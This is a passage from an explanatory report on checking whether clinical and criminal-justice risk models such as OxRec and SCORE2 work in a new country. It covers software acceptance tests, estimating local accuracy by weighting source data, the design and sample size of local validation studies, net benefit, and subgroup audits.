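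He also pointed out that the faults were in the local software, which OxRec's developers had no part in writing. This is fair, and it means that published evidence about OxRec could not have protected the Dutch services from them. He rejected the criticism that the tool relies on old Swedish data, since his team had adapted it for the Netherlands. But the individual items still have their Swedish weights.

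The probation services defend themselves by saying that officers make the final judgement. The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, a Dutch government listing that the services updated in December 2025, says that the score supports rather than replaces professional judgement. It also says that the services are repeating the Dutch validation, but it doesn't mention the faults, which the inspectorate had reported to them in July.

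The inspectorate found reasons to doubt that officers could have compensated for the errors in the scores. Officers' judgement matched OxRec's in 78% of cases. This doesn't prove that the score influenced them, but the software showed it to them just before asking for their own view. A training podcast told them that their judgement alone was about as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that an officer who disagreed with the category could check whether the score was only one or two points short of the next one. That advice was useless because scores for general reoffending were wrong by five or six points on average.

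### The suspension

The services paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, seven months after they learned of the faults. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), a set of written answers to parliament, the junior justice minister said that the services could not have paused it earlier because they first had to agree new ways of working. At the usual rate, officers would have used the tool about 25,000 times in those seven months, including some uses while the formulas were still swapped.

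According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's response to the inspectorate, the probation services corrected the swap in autumn 2025. While OxRec is paused, officers use their structured questionnaire and have a colleague check the advice. The services want to bring OxRec back, but only after a full software check. They did not pause the tools for sexual offences.

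The ministry also said that nobody can establish afterwards whether the faults changed any advice, because nobody can reconstruct what an officer would otherwise have thought. This is true of the advice, but the scores can be recalculated if the services have kept the answers that officers entered. The services could run those answers through the correct formula and count the real people who got the wrong category. That would replace the disputed 21% with a measured figure and identify the cases most worth reviewing.

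### An acceptance test

Checking the software's results by hand would have revealed the Dutch faults. Under OxRec's Dutch formula for violent reoffending within two years, given earlier, a prisoner whose sum is zero has a risk of 21.9%. Drug use adds 0.4117 to the sum, which raises the risk to 28.7%. If the installed software gives different figures for these two people, it has a fault. Entering the same person as a non-prisoner would have exposed the swap, because the software would have shown a higher risk than for the prisoner.

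A tester can also calculate a weight from the software's output. With formulas of this type, changing one answer changes ln(−ln(1 − risk)) by the weight times the multiplier, which is 0.76 here. The risks of 21.9% and 28.7% give the correct weight of 0.41. The tester needs the unrounded figures because any weight between about 0.36 and 0.48 could produce risks that round to 22% and 29%, so an error as small as the one in the Dutch drug weight could go unnoticed.

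Any deployer can run the following test, ideally before paying for the software:

1. Record the version number and get the full formula. If the supplier keeps it secret, ask for a set of worked cases with unrounded results.
2. Have someone who did not build the software calculate the expected risk for one typical person, then for the same person with each answer changed in turn. Repeat this for every group that has its own formula. For SCORE2, the 50-year-old smoker described earlier should come out at 5.9% in a low-risk country and 14.0% in a very-high-risk one.
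3. Enter the cases on the screen that staff will use, because the fault may be in the form and not the formula. Look into any difference larger than rounding can explain.
4. Try the awkward cases: a sentence of exactly six months, a risk of 29.6% when the category changes at 30%, a blank answer, and a cholesterol value in the wrong unit. A reading of 5.5 mmol/L is about 213 mg/dL, and software that expects the first unit should refuse the second.
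5. After any correction or update, run every case again, including those that passed.

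## Estimating local accuracy when local outcomes are missing

A ministry that has matched its inputs and tested its software still can't measure a model's accuracy until it knows what happened to the people the model scored. That takes ten years for SCORE2 and at least two for OxRec, or longer where courts are slow. Old records can shorten the wait, but in some places nobody recorded the outcome, or too few people had it for the records to be useful.

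Such a deployer usually has local inputs, such as ages, blood pressures and previous convictions. If it can also get data from the source population, it can estimate the model's local accuracy. The estimate depends on an assumption about how the two populations differ, so the deployer should decide on that assumption before calculating anything.

### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, asked when an experimental result from one population holds in another where nobody can run the experiment. They observed that researchers readily list reasons a result might not carry over but seldom state the assumptions under which it would. An analyst who uses their *selection diagram* has to state those assumptions.

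A selection diagram starts as a causal diagram that applies to both populations, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The analyst then adds a node called S, with an arrow to every variable that might arise differently in the two populations. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that the variable arises in the same way in both. If S points to every variable, the analyst can't rely on the populations having anything in common.

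Take a heart-risk model that moves to a country with older people and fewer statin prescriptions. S points to age. It also points to heart attacks, because people with the same inputs have a higher risk where fewer of them get statins. If both countries record statin use, the analyst can add it to the diagram, point S at statins and remove the arrow to heart attacks. Recording one more variable has then made the difference something the analyst can adjust for. (Van Amsterdam's result about which accuracy measure holds rests on simple diagrams of the same kind.)

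In Pearl and Bareinboim's first example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If S points only to age, the answer is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here *z* is an age group, *do(x)* means that researchers gave everyone treatment *x*, and the star marks New York. The formula averages the Los Angeles results for each age group, weighting each by that group's share of New York's population.

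In their second example, the researchers recorded language skills instead of age, and the two cities differ in those skills. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learned the language younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting. The data can look identical in both cases, so deciding whether to adjust requires knowing how the difference arose.

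Time served may have caused the same problem when researchers applied OxRec in Tajikistan. An analyst who knew about the 2019 amnesty could have drawn an arrow from S to time served and questioned that item's weight before anyone was released.

### Weighting the source data

Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, use the same kind of averaging to estimate a risk model's accuracy. They make two assumptions:

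- **Same risk for the same inputs.** People with identical inputs have the same chance of the outcome in both populations.
- **Overlap.** Every type of person in the target population could also turn up in the source data.

A deployer can check the overlap by comparing inputs, but checking whether the risks match requires local outcomes, which it doesn't have. Unlike the model-based AUC described earlier, the method does not assume that the model's predictions are correct.

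Steingrimsson and colleagues measure accuracy by squared error, the square of the difference between a person's outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it did not) and the predicted probability. The average squared error for a yes-or-no outcome is the *Brier score*, and lower is better.

An input is a *prediction error modifier* if the size of the model's errors varies with it. Suppose the average squared error is 0.05 among young people and 0.20 among old people, and that the local population is older than the source population:

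| | Young | Old | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source people | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Local people | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Average squared error in the source data | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Weight (local people ÷ source people) | 0.5 | 3 | |
| Total error after weighting | 20 | 120 | 140 |

The developers would report an error of 0.08. The estimate for the local population is 140/1,000, or 0.14.

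With two groups this is easy to do by hand. OxRec has 14 items, though, and few people share the same answers to all of them, so an analyst has to estimate the weights:

1. Take source records that the developers did not use to build the model, with inputs and outcomes, and add the local records, which have inputs only.
2. Fit a second model that estimates, from the inputs, the probability that a record is local.
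3. Give each source person a weight equal to the probability of being local divided by the probability of being from the source. This is the *inverse-odds weight*.
4. Multiply each source person's squared error by the weight, add up the results and divide by the number of local people.

As a formula, with *y* for the outcome (1 or 0), *p* for the predicted probability and *x* for the inputs:

$$\text{local error} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{local}}}\sum_{i \text{ in source}} w_i\,(y_i - p_i)^2 \qquad w_i = \frac{\Pr(\text{local} \mid x_i)}{\Pr(\text{source} \mid x_i)}$$

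In the example, 400 of the 1,200 young people are local, so each young person's weight is (1/3)/(2/3), or 0.5, as in the table.

Steingrimsson and colleagues tested the formula on simulated data in which errors grew with the single input and the target population had higher values of it. Over 10,000 runs, the squared error estimated from the source data averaged 22.5 (the outcome was a quantity, so these are not Brier scores). The true error in the target population was 45.8, and the weighted estimate also averaged 45.8. It was equally close for a model they deliberately misspecified. They built the simulation so that both assumptions held, so the results show that the calculation works but not whether real populations meet the assumptions.

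A higher Brier score does not necessarily mean worse predictions. Even when a predicted risk *p* is exactly right, its average squared error is *p*(1−*p*), which is 0.05 when the risk is 5.3% and 0.20 when it is 27.6%. The rise from 0.08 to 0.14 could therefore come entirely from older people's outcomes being harder to predict. A deployer should also ask for the weighted O/E ratio, the weighted number of outcomes in the source data divided by the weighted sum of predictions. Statisticians have extended the approach to the AUC.

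The estimate is imprecise when few of the original records resemble the local group. If an analyst weighted 10,000 of OxRec's Swedish records to match the Tajik group, the 400 people who had served two years or more would have to represent the 85% of Tajik prisoners who had done so, and each would count about 21 times. A standard measure of the information left is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By that measure, the 10,000 records would give about as much information as 550 unweighted ones, even before weighting for any other item.

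### When the same inputs mean different risks

Weighting the Chinese records to match Japanese ages, body mass and blood tests would have missed most of the error in the diabetes model that predicted twice as many cases as occurred in Japan, because the model's inputs did not explain why diabetes was rarer there.

Such failures are common in records like those hospitals and courts keep. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) contrasts such records with image data, where a picture of a given object gets the same label nearly everywhere. In tables of personal data, unrecorded variables often change the relationship between inputs and outcome. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) shows this with a model trained on people in West Virginia and applied in Maryland. When the researchers left education out of the inputs, the relationship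 between the remaining inputs and the outcome differed between the states. The paper points out that collecting an extra input is often cheaper than collecting enough data in the new place. Steingrimsson and colleagues note that weights can include variables the risk model doesn't use, so a deployer using weights can also add variables if they are recorded for both populations.

Where doubt remains, an analyst can work out how wrong the estimate would be if the risks differed by a given amount. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, do this with a single number, η. If *p* is the risk for people with certain inputs in the source population and *q* is the risk for the same kind of people locally, then for a yes-or-no outcome

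$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{\eta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The local and foreign risks are equal when η is 0, and everyone's odds of the outcome are twice as high locally when η is 0.69. Nobody can estimate η from inputs alone, but a ministry that knows its base rate, perhaps from national statistics, can find the value of η that reproduces that rate.

Suppose the model in the earlier example gives every young person a risk of 5.3% and every old person 27.6%, and both figures are right in the source population. For 1,000 local people it predicts 187 outcomes, but national statistics show 300.

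| | Risk, young | Risk, old | Outcomes per 1,000 local people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risks as in the source population | 5.3% | 27.6% | 187 | 0.14 |
| Odds doubled for everyone | 10.0% | 43.3% | 300 | 0.20 |

Doubling the odds reproduces the national figure, and the estimated error rises to 0.20. The O/E ratio, 300/187 or 1.6, is more useful and requires no weighting. The deployer can calculate it with only the model's predictions for local people and a reliable total of local outcomes, without linking them person by person. The total has to use the developer's outcome definition and cover the same kind of people.

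If the local base rate is uncertain, the analyst can estimate accuracy over a range of rates. Steingrimsson and colleagues tested this on an American study of heart surgery, treating patients who had declined to join a randomised trial as the source population and those who had joined as the target. Of those who declined, 18.6% died within ten years. When the researchers varied the assumed death rate in the target population from half to double that figure, the estimated Brier score ranged from 0.11 to 0.27.

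Most of that range comes from the assumed death rate. Giving every patient the average risk of 18.6% would score between about 0.09 and 0.27 over the same range of death rates, so the analysis cannot establish that the model does any better. The example was meant to illustrate the method, but it also shows that an estimate is of little use to someone who can't narrow down the local base rate.

*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) uses the same adjustment to estimate sensitivity, and gives each source study its own η. Both versions apply one η to everyone from a given source population, but SCORE2's errors in The Hague were much larger for poorer people. A ministry that expects such differences should vary η by group, using separate base rates if it has them.

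### What the developer has to share

All of this requires more than the published formula. Weighting requires individual source records with inputs and outcomes, ideally ones the developers did not use to build the model. Foreign health and prison registers are often closed to outsiders, but there are ways around this.

The simplest method is to ask the developer for a table of errors, predicted risks and observed outcomes by group, such as age band and sex. The deployer can then average these figures, weighting each group by its share of the local population, as in the worked example. The table covers only the characteristics the developer chose, so the deployer should ask for those on which its population differs most from the developer's.

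Alternatively, the developer can do the weighting, with the deployer sending only summaries of its patient population, such as averages, and keeping the patients' records at home. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) presents a method for analysts who have full source records but only summaries of the target population. The method accounts for the uncertainty in summaries from a small local sample, and the developer's calculation should too.

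In *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics*, El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2023) tested a version of this idea on five American databases. They built models to predict five outcomes, including fractures and seizures, in people taking medication for depression. To estimate a model's accuracy in a second database, they weighted the records in the original one until its summary figures matched the second's. They then compared the estimate with the model's true accuracy in the second database. For models with age, sex and 84 items of medical history, the estimated AUC was usually closer to the truth than the AUC from the original database. For models with only age and sex, the estimate was sometimes further from the truth. In some cases the method gave no estimate, probably because the databases overlapped too little. For example, 97% of people in one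 database were 65 or over, compared with fewer than 1% in another.

The estimated Brier scores were very accurate, but this is less impressive because each outcome affected between about 0.3% and 5% of people, and for outcomes that rare the score mostly reflects how common the outcome is. The test also used separate summaries for people who had the outcome and people who did not, so it fits a deployer that can get published counts of local outcomes but not the records behind them. A deployer with no outcome data would have to use summaries of its whole population, which El-Hay and colleagues mention as possible but did not test.

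### Scoring how similar local patients are

*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers share an *autoencoder* instead of their patient records. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress each patient's data into a few numbers and then rebuild the original. If developers train it on source patients, it rebuilds similar patients' data well and unfamiliar patients' data badly, so the size of the error is a score for how much a patient differs from the source population. A hospital can run the autoencoder on its own patients without seeing anyone else's data, and the developer has to train it only once.

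Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested weighting on 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had a new heart valve fitted through a blood vessel. They built a model to predict death within 30 days using data from four of the hospitals, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each hospital in turn. The model did worse at four hospitals than its internal validation had suggested. When the researchers weighted the test hospital's patients to resemble those in the development data, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of the four. It persisted at the fourth, which suggests that the model itself may be less reliable than it had seemed.

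Azizmalayeri and colleagues also split each hospital's patients into those who resembled the development patients and those who did not. The Brier score was markedly worse for the unfamiliar patients at every hospital. Unfamiliar patients made up a substantial share at three hospitals, where the researchers recommend adapting the model. At the other two, they would use the model unchanged and have the software flag unfamiliar patients to avoid giving them unreliable predictions.

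These results are less firm than they look because only 3.3% of the patients died, or about 45 to 80 per hospital. The researchers divided each hospital's patients into ten groups by similarity, which left an average of four to eight deaths per group, so a jump in error from one group to the next could easily be chance. The Brier score also rises when more patients die. Unfamiliar patients may have been sicker, in which case the model could still have been right about their risk. An O/E ratio for each group would help to settle this. All five hospitals were Dutch, so the study doesn't test moving a model between countries. Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural cut-off between similar and dissimilar patients, and that the method may work poorly when the source data are few or very mixed.

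The similarity scores can be calculated without outcomes, but every accuracy figure in the study required them. A deployer without outcomes would learn only how many of its people are unlike those in the source data, though that can still be a valuable warning. If the cut-off is set so that one in ten source patients exceeds it, and half the local patients do, the published accuracy was measured on a population quite different from the local one. Such scores would probably have picked out many of the Tajik prisoners, but they would not have detected a problem like the one in Japan, where the error did not come from unusual inputs.

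### Decisions an estimate can support

An estimate of local accuracy can be enough to reject a model. If a service needs to rank people and the weighted AUC is close to 0.5 because the local population is uniform, the model will not help unless its inputs predict much better locally than they did where it was developed. A service can also reject a model whose estimated error is unacceptable at every plausible base rate. A poor O/E ratio alone is a weaker reason, because re-estimating the baseline risk may correct it.

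An estimate can also narrow down a list of candidate models. A deployer that knows its base rate can favour models from source populations with a similar one, as *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* recommends. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (2026) puts limits on the difference between two models' errors before local outcomes are available. Comparing models can be easier than judging one alone, because two models that give a person the same risk make the same error whatever happens to that person, so only the people on whom they disagree affect the difference between their errors.

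A good estimate is not enough to approve a model, because it assumes that local people have the same risks as similar people abroad, and local validation is done largely to test that assumption. El-Hay and colleagues recommend their method for ruling out poor models early and expect that a real external validation will probably still be unavoidable. For an outcome that occurs within 30 days, such as death after a valve procedure, a hospital with enough patients can collect the outcomes itself and has little reason to rely on an estimate.

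When local outcomes will take a long time to collect, the estimate helps to plan the study that collects them. At the worked example's rate of 187 outcomes per 1,000 people, a ministry that wants 200 outcomes has to follow about 1,070 people. If the true local rate is half that, it needs about 2,140, so it should plan for the lowest base rate it considers plausible. It should also recruit extra people from any group that is common locally but rare in the source data, because the estimate is least reliable for them.

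## Running a local validation study

In a local validation study, researchers score people from the target population with the software that staff will use, find out which of them had the outcome, and compare the scores with the outcomes. The comparison is quick once the data exist. Studies more often go wrong in choosing whose scores and outcomes to include.

### Whose records to use

The study should use consecutive cases, meaning everyone the model would have scored in a set period, such as all prisoners released in one year. Staff who choose the cases themselves tend to pick people with full files, who may be sicker or more closely supervised than the rest. Research data can also leave out part of the population. Riley and colleagues point out that UK Biobank covers only people aged 40 to 69, so testing a model on it doesn't show how well the model works for anyone younger or older.

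The study must use only inputs that staff would have had when they needed the score. For a model that surgeons use before an operation, this excludes anything recorded during the operation. The analyst should handle missing inputs the same way the live software will. If the software does not score people with incomplete records, the study should report how many people that leaves out.

Predictions and outcomes must cover the same length of time. Suppose a ten-year model correctly predicts 100 heart attacks among 1,000 people. An analyst who counts heart attacks after five years will find about 50 and conclude that the model predicts twice the true risk. Counting people who leave the study as healthy causes a similar error. If 200 of the 1,000 move away after five years, the analyst will miss about ten heart attacks and calculate an O/E ratio of 0.90. Standard methods for incomplete follow-up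 count each person only for the time they were observed. They assume that people who leave have the same risk as people who stay, which is doubtful for released prisoners who disappear.

A deployer can test a model on old records immediately, but a full test of SCORE2 needs people whom doctors assessed at least ten years ago, and treatment has changed since. Similar changes halved EuroSCORE's O/E ratio in a decade. New cases reflect today's care, and staff can record every input as the developer defined it, but they must wait ten years to observe a ten-year outcome. For deaths within 30 days, new cases are clearly better. For slower outcomes, a deployer can test the model on old records now while it starts collecting new cases. It can check the model on the new cases early if the developers published a baseline for a shorter period, as OxRec's did for one year.

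### When staff follow up only the high scorers

Tracing outcomes is often the most expensive part of the study. High scorers are easiest to trace because clinics see them again and probation services keep supervising them, while low scorers stop appearing in the records.

In an earlier example, a model predicted a 5% risk for 100 people and a 40% risk for another 100, but their observed risks were 10% and 35%. A service that followed up only the second group would find an O/E ratio of 0.88 and conclude that the model overstates risk. If it then lowered every prediction, the predictions for the first group would become less accurate, because that group's risk was already twice what the model predicted.

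Tracing a few low scorers helps only if the analyst allows for how few were traced. Suppose a tool flags 200 of 1,000 people. Of those flagged, 60 have the outcome, as do 40 of the other 800. The service traces all 200 flagged people and a random 160 of the rest.

| | Truth | Traced cases only | Traced cases, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, had the outcome | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Flagged, did not | 140 | 140 | 140 |
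| Not flagged, had the outcome | 40 | 8 | 8 × 5 = 40 |
| Not flagged, did not | 760 | 152 | 152 × 5 = 760 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 88% | 60% |
| Specificity | 84% | 52% | 84% |

The weight is 5 because the service traced one in five of the unflagged people. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, recommend this design when the outcome is rare and checking a file is slow. They applied it to an algorithm for finding recurrent breast cancer in 3,336 patients' records, with 125 to 175 unflagged files to review for each outcome.

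Weighting removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. Their formula gives a 95% interval of about 45% to 73% for the sensitivity in the example. Even if the 160 files had contained no missed cases, there could still have been as many as 16 among the 800.

The sample of low scorers has to be random. If doctors decide which low scorers to test, they will pick the ones who look ill, and multiplying by five will overstate the number of missed cases. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) explains how to correct for this when the choice of whom to test depended only on the score and on recorded facts such as age, sex and symptoms. The choice often depends on unrecorded facts too, and the corrections then need further assumptions that cannot be tested with the data.

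A model can rank people backwards when it is used on people who were never tested for the outcome. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG, a trace of the heart's electrical activity) which emergency patients would need a blocked artery opened or bypassed. Doctors can establish this only by passing a tube into the heart's arteries, so the training data covered only patients who had that test. Among those patients, the models had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77. Among patients who were not sent for the test, their AUCs for predicting death or another serious heart event within 30 days were 0.38 to 0.48, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

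The model trained on unstable angina probably failed in untested patients because doctors give the invasive test to patients with a normal trace only if something else worries them, such as severe pain or a blood result. Many of those patients turn out to be ill, so a model trained only on tested patients treats a normal trace as a danger sign. The two groups had different outcomes, so their AUCs are not strictly comparable. But models trained on kinds of heart attack that show on a trace, using data from a hospital in Chongqing, scored 0.68 to 0.71 for the same 30-day outcome in untested American patients. The model trained on unstable angina, which often leaves the trace normal, scored 0.31, so the choice of outcome can't explain the whole drop in AUC. A hospital can guard against this problem by including untested patients in its study and using an outcome that does not depend on testing,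 such as death or a later emergency admission.

### How many people the study needs

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, give four calculations, one each for the O/E ratio, the calibration slope, the AUC and net benefit. The study needs the largest of the four answers. For the O/E ratio, the number of people is

$$N = \frac{1-\phi}{\phi \times \text{SE}^2}$$

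where φ is the base rate and SE is the standard error the deployer is willing to accept for the natural logarithm of the ratio. A standard error of 0.051 means that if the measured ratio is 1, the 95% interval runs from 0.90 to 1.11. With a base rate of 10%, the study needs 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.051²), or about 3,460 people, of whom about 346 will have the outcome. Doubling the standard error cuts the number to a quarter.

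| Base rate | People needed for 0.90 to 1.11 | Outcomes | People needed for 0.82 to 1.22 | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18,840 | 377 | 4,710 | 94 |
| 5% | 7,300 | 365 | 1,830 | 91 |
| 10% | 3,460 | 346 | 865 | 87 |
| 20% | 1,540 | 308 | 385 | 77 |

The wider interval is often good enough for a rare outcome. At a base rate of 2%, it means the true rate is between about 1.6% and 2.4%, and few decisions depend on a difference that small.

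The slope calculation depends on how widely the model's predictions are spread. If *p* is a person's predicted risk and the model is well calibrated, the formula reduces to

$$N = \frac{1}{\text{SE}^2 \times I \times V}$$

where *I* is the average of *p*(1−*p*), and *V* is the variance of the predicted log-odds, counting each person in proportion to *p*(1−*p*). A uniform population has a small *V* and needs a bigger study, because it is hard to tell whether predictions are spread correctly when they are all alike.

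The AUC calculation needs only the base rate and a guess at the AUC, for which the developers' corrected figure is a reasonable start. The net benefit calculation also needs the decision threshold and the sensitivity and specificity expected there. For a base rate of 10%, an AUC of 0.80 and bell-shaped log-odds among people with and without the outcome, the four answers are roughly:

| Measure | Width of the 95% interval | People | Outcomes |
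|---|---|---|---|
| O/E ratio | 0.2 | 3,460 | 346 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 1,870 | 187 |
| AUC | 0.1 | 840 | 84 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold, as a share of its maximum | 0.2 | 1,180 | 118 |

If the deployer accepts the wider interval for the O/E ratio, 865 people are enough for that measure, and the slope then decides the size of the study. The slope also decided it in the paper's own example, a model of which covid-19 patients would deteriorate in hospital, with a base rate of 43%. It required 949 people and 408 outcomes, compared with 423 people for the O/E ratio and 347 for the AUC. (The command printed for the Stata software asks for an O/E interval 0.12 wide where the text says 0.22. Anyone who copies it will get about 1,400 people for the O/E ratio.)

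These numbers exceed the rule of thumb of 100 to 200 outcomes that many studies follow. Riley and colleagues simulated studies of a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model to see how much chance alone could distort the calibration curve. With 949 people, the observed risk at a given prediction varied between studies by about 5 to 15 percentage points. With 100 outcomes it varied by 20 to 25 points, which could make the model look badly miscalibrated. The calculation should also allow for missing data. If 5% of people will lack an outcome or an input, the study has to recruit 999 to end up with 949.

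### Net benefit

The AUC and the calibration measures don't show whether decisions improve when staff use the model. Net benefit does, by counting the people whom the model correctly flags and subtracting the false alarms, weighted by the harm that the threshold implies. For a threshold *t*,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

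The weight comes from the threshold. A doctor who treats only people at 10% risk or above must consider treating and not treating equally good at exactly 10%. Among ten people at that risk, one benefits and nine are treated needlessly, so the doctor values one benefit as much as avoiding nine needless treatments. Each needless treatment therefore has a weight of 1/9.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people will have the outcome, and a model flags 80 of them along with 300 of the 900 who won't. At a risk threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.080 − 0.300/9, or 0.047. Treating everyone gives 0.100 − 0.900/9, which is 0, and treating nobody also gives 0. Using the model is therefore as good as correctly flagging 47 of every 1,000 people with no false alarms.

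The same formula works for reoffending. In OxRec's Swedish test at a threshold of 20%, the tool flagged 924 people who reoffended violently and 1,587 who did not, out of 6,716. Each false alarm counts a quarter as much as a correct flag, on the assumption that the benefit of one useful offer of help equals the harm of four unnecessary ones. The net benefit was therefore 0.079, compared with 0.008 for offering help to everyone. This result can't be used to justify longer detention, where a false alarm does far more harm.

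People disagree about thresholds, so the study should calculate net benefit over a range of them and plot the results as a decision curve. For ADNEX, which estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous, clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a doctor accepts 19 unnecessary major operations for each necessary one, and at 40%, 1.5.

### Deciding beforehand what counts as good enough

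A ministry that has already paid for software has reasons to find any result acceptable. The deployer should therefore write down what results it will accept before anyone sees the outcomes. Clinicians or probation staff should help choose these thresholds, along with patients or others the scores affect.

A minimum AUC is hard to justify as the only criterion. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that there is no AUC above which a model becomes useful, because the AUC does not account for the harm done by each kind of mistake. They also reject rules such as "at least 90% sensitivity", which a model can meet by flagging nearly everybody, as the stroke models in older British men did.

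Calibration limits are easier to defend if they are based on the treatment decision. Suppose a clinic treats people at 10% predicted risk, and its doctors would accept a true risk of 8% to 12.5% at that threshold. The O/E ratio should then be between 0.80 and 1.25, and the calibration curve should stay within the same limits near the threshold. The clinic can also require the model to have a higher net benefit than treating everyone, treating no one, or keeping its present method.

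The rules should also cover uncertain results. If the study finds an O/E ratio of 0.90 with 346 outcomes among 3,460 people, the interval runs from 0.81 to 0.99, which is inside the limits, so the model passes. If it finds the same ratio with 60 outcomes among 600 people, the interval runs from 0.71 to 1.14, and the clinic can't yet say whether the model passes.

Statisticians disagree about applying the same rule to net benefit. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, argue that when the options cost about the same, a decision-maker should choose the one with the highest expected net benefit and consider uncertainty only when deciding whether to collect more data. That is sensible for a free formula that a clinic can drop next month, but less convincing for a national contract that is expensive to leave,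 where it may be worth waiting for a clearer answer.

### Reading the results together

The analyst should start with the calibration plot, which sets predicted risk on the horizontal axis against observed risk on the vertical. A smooth curve along the diagonal means that the predictions are right, and a curve below it means that they are too high. Many studies plot only ten points, one for each tenth of the predictions, which can hide the worst errors. Riley and colleagues show this with a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, tested on 38,642 people. Nine of the ten points were at predictions below 20%. The smooth curve showed that the predictions were good up to 15% and then much too high, with the largest errors at predictions far above the top group's average.

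The model's poor calibration slope, 0.72, does not seem to be a reason to reject it. The relevant thresholds were probably between 5% and 10%, where the predictions were accurate, and at every threshold the model had a higher net benefit than treating everyone. A doctor would treat a patient with a true risk of 40% as high-risk whether the model predicted 40% or 60%.

The same paper's model of breast cancer recurrence had an acceptable calibration slope but underestimated risk overall. Because about half the women relapsed within five years, using the model was no better than treating everyone when the risk threshold for treatment was below 38%. A hospital that gives a mild drug at 20% risk would gain nothing from the model, but one considering a harsh treatment at 50% might benefit.

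A poor calibration slope may not matter if the errors are far from the decision threshold, and a model with a fair AUC may be useless if the best choice is to treat everyone. If the net benefit is low, the AUC and the O/E ratio help to show whether the problem is the ranking or the stated risks. Wrong risks are usually easier to correct than poor ranking. The study should also show how predictions are distributed among people with and without the outcome, because if a model puts almost everyone at 8 to 12%, small differences will change many decisions.

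### Subgroups

The deployer should choose the subgroups before the analysis and have a reason for each. Good candidates are groups that are common locally but rare in the source population, groups for which foreign studies found errors, and groups that the law protects from discrimination. In The Hague, this would have meant testing SCORE2 by income and origin, where its errors were largest.

Most validation studies are too small to check calibration in minority groups. If a minority makes up 5% of the 3,460 people in the worked example, it contributes 173 people and about 17 outcomes. An observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 1 in that group has a confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.56, so the study could miss an error of 50% in either direction. Estimating the ratio as precisely for that group as for the whole sample would take a study of 69,200 people, unless it recruited extra members of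 the group.

Finding no significant difference for a small group is weak evidence that none exists. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, ran subgroup audits on synthetic data with planted differences. The number of significant differences they found had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the gap in error rates, and of 0.78 once they divided each gap by the smallest gap the audit could detect. These figures do not apply directly to any hospital, but they show how an audit can miss a real difference without any sign that it has done so.

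Testing many groups risks false alarms. A service that checks 20 groups with 95% intervals should expect about one, even when the model is right for every group. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) recommends correcting for the number of tests and reporting the smallest difference the study could have detected. It treats a warning sign as a reason to investigate, not as proof that a model is biased.

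When a group is too small to judge, the report should state that the model's accuracy for that group is unknown and give the interval, not state that the study found no difference. The deployer can then recruit more people from that group, as long as it weights them back to their real share when calculating the overall figures. In the example, 865 members would narrow the interval to 0.82 to 1.22, so the study would need about 690 more. The deployer can also go further back in the records for that group, or pool data with other places where the group lives. If none of this is possible, the deployer has to decide whether to use the model for these people at all, and staff who do use it should know that it is untested for them. *Ewert* suggests that a public body should not leave the question unanswered, because the failure to check was what broke the law in that case.

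### Studies for small or poor jurisdictions

A country with 60 relevant outcomes in a decade cannot meet these targets alone. Six such countries could pool 360 outcomes in a joint study that uses the same definitions and follow-up. Each country's own O/E ratio would still be uncertain by nearly 30% in either direction. If the six ratios differ no more than expected by chance, the pooled ratio is a reasonable guide for all six countries. If they differ more, the pooled ratio may be wrong for all of them, and each country should rely mainly on its own result. The joint study should therefore report each country's figures as well as the pooled ones.

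A small study can also be worth running alone if it states its uncertainty. Before paying for an existing dataset, a ministry can use the sample-size formulas in reverse to estimate how precise the results would be. A set of 800 records with a base rate of 10% would give an O/E interval of about 0.81 to 1.23. That is precise enough to detect a model that predicts twice the actual risk, as the Chinese diabetes formula did in Japan, but not one that overstates risk by a tenth. Tracing only a random sample of low scorers also saves money.

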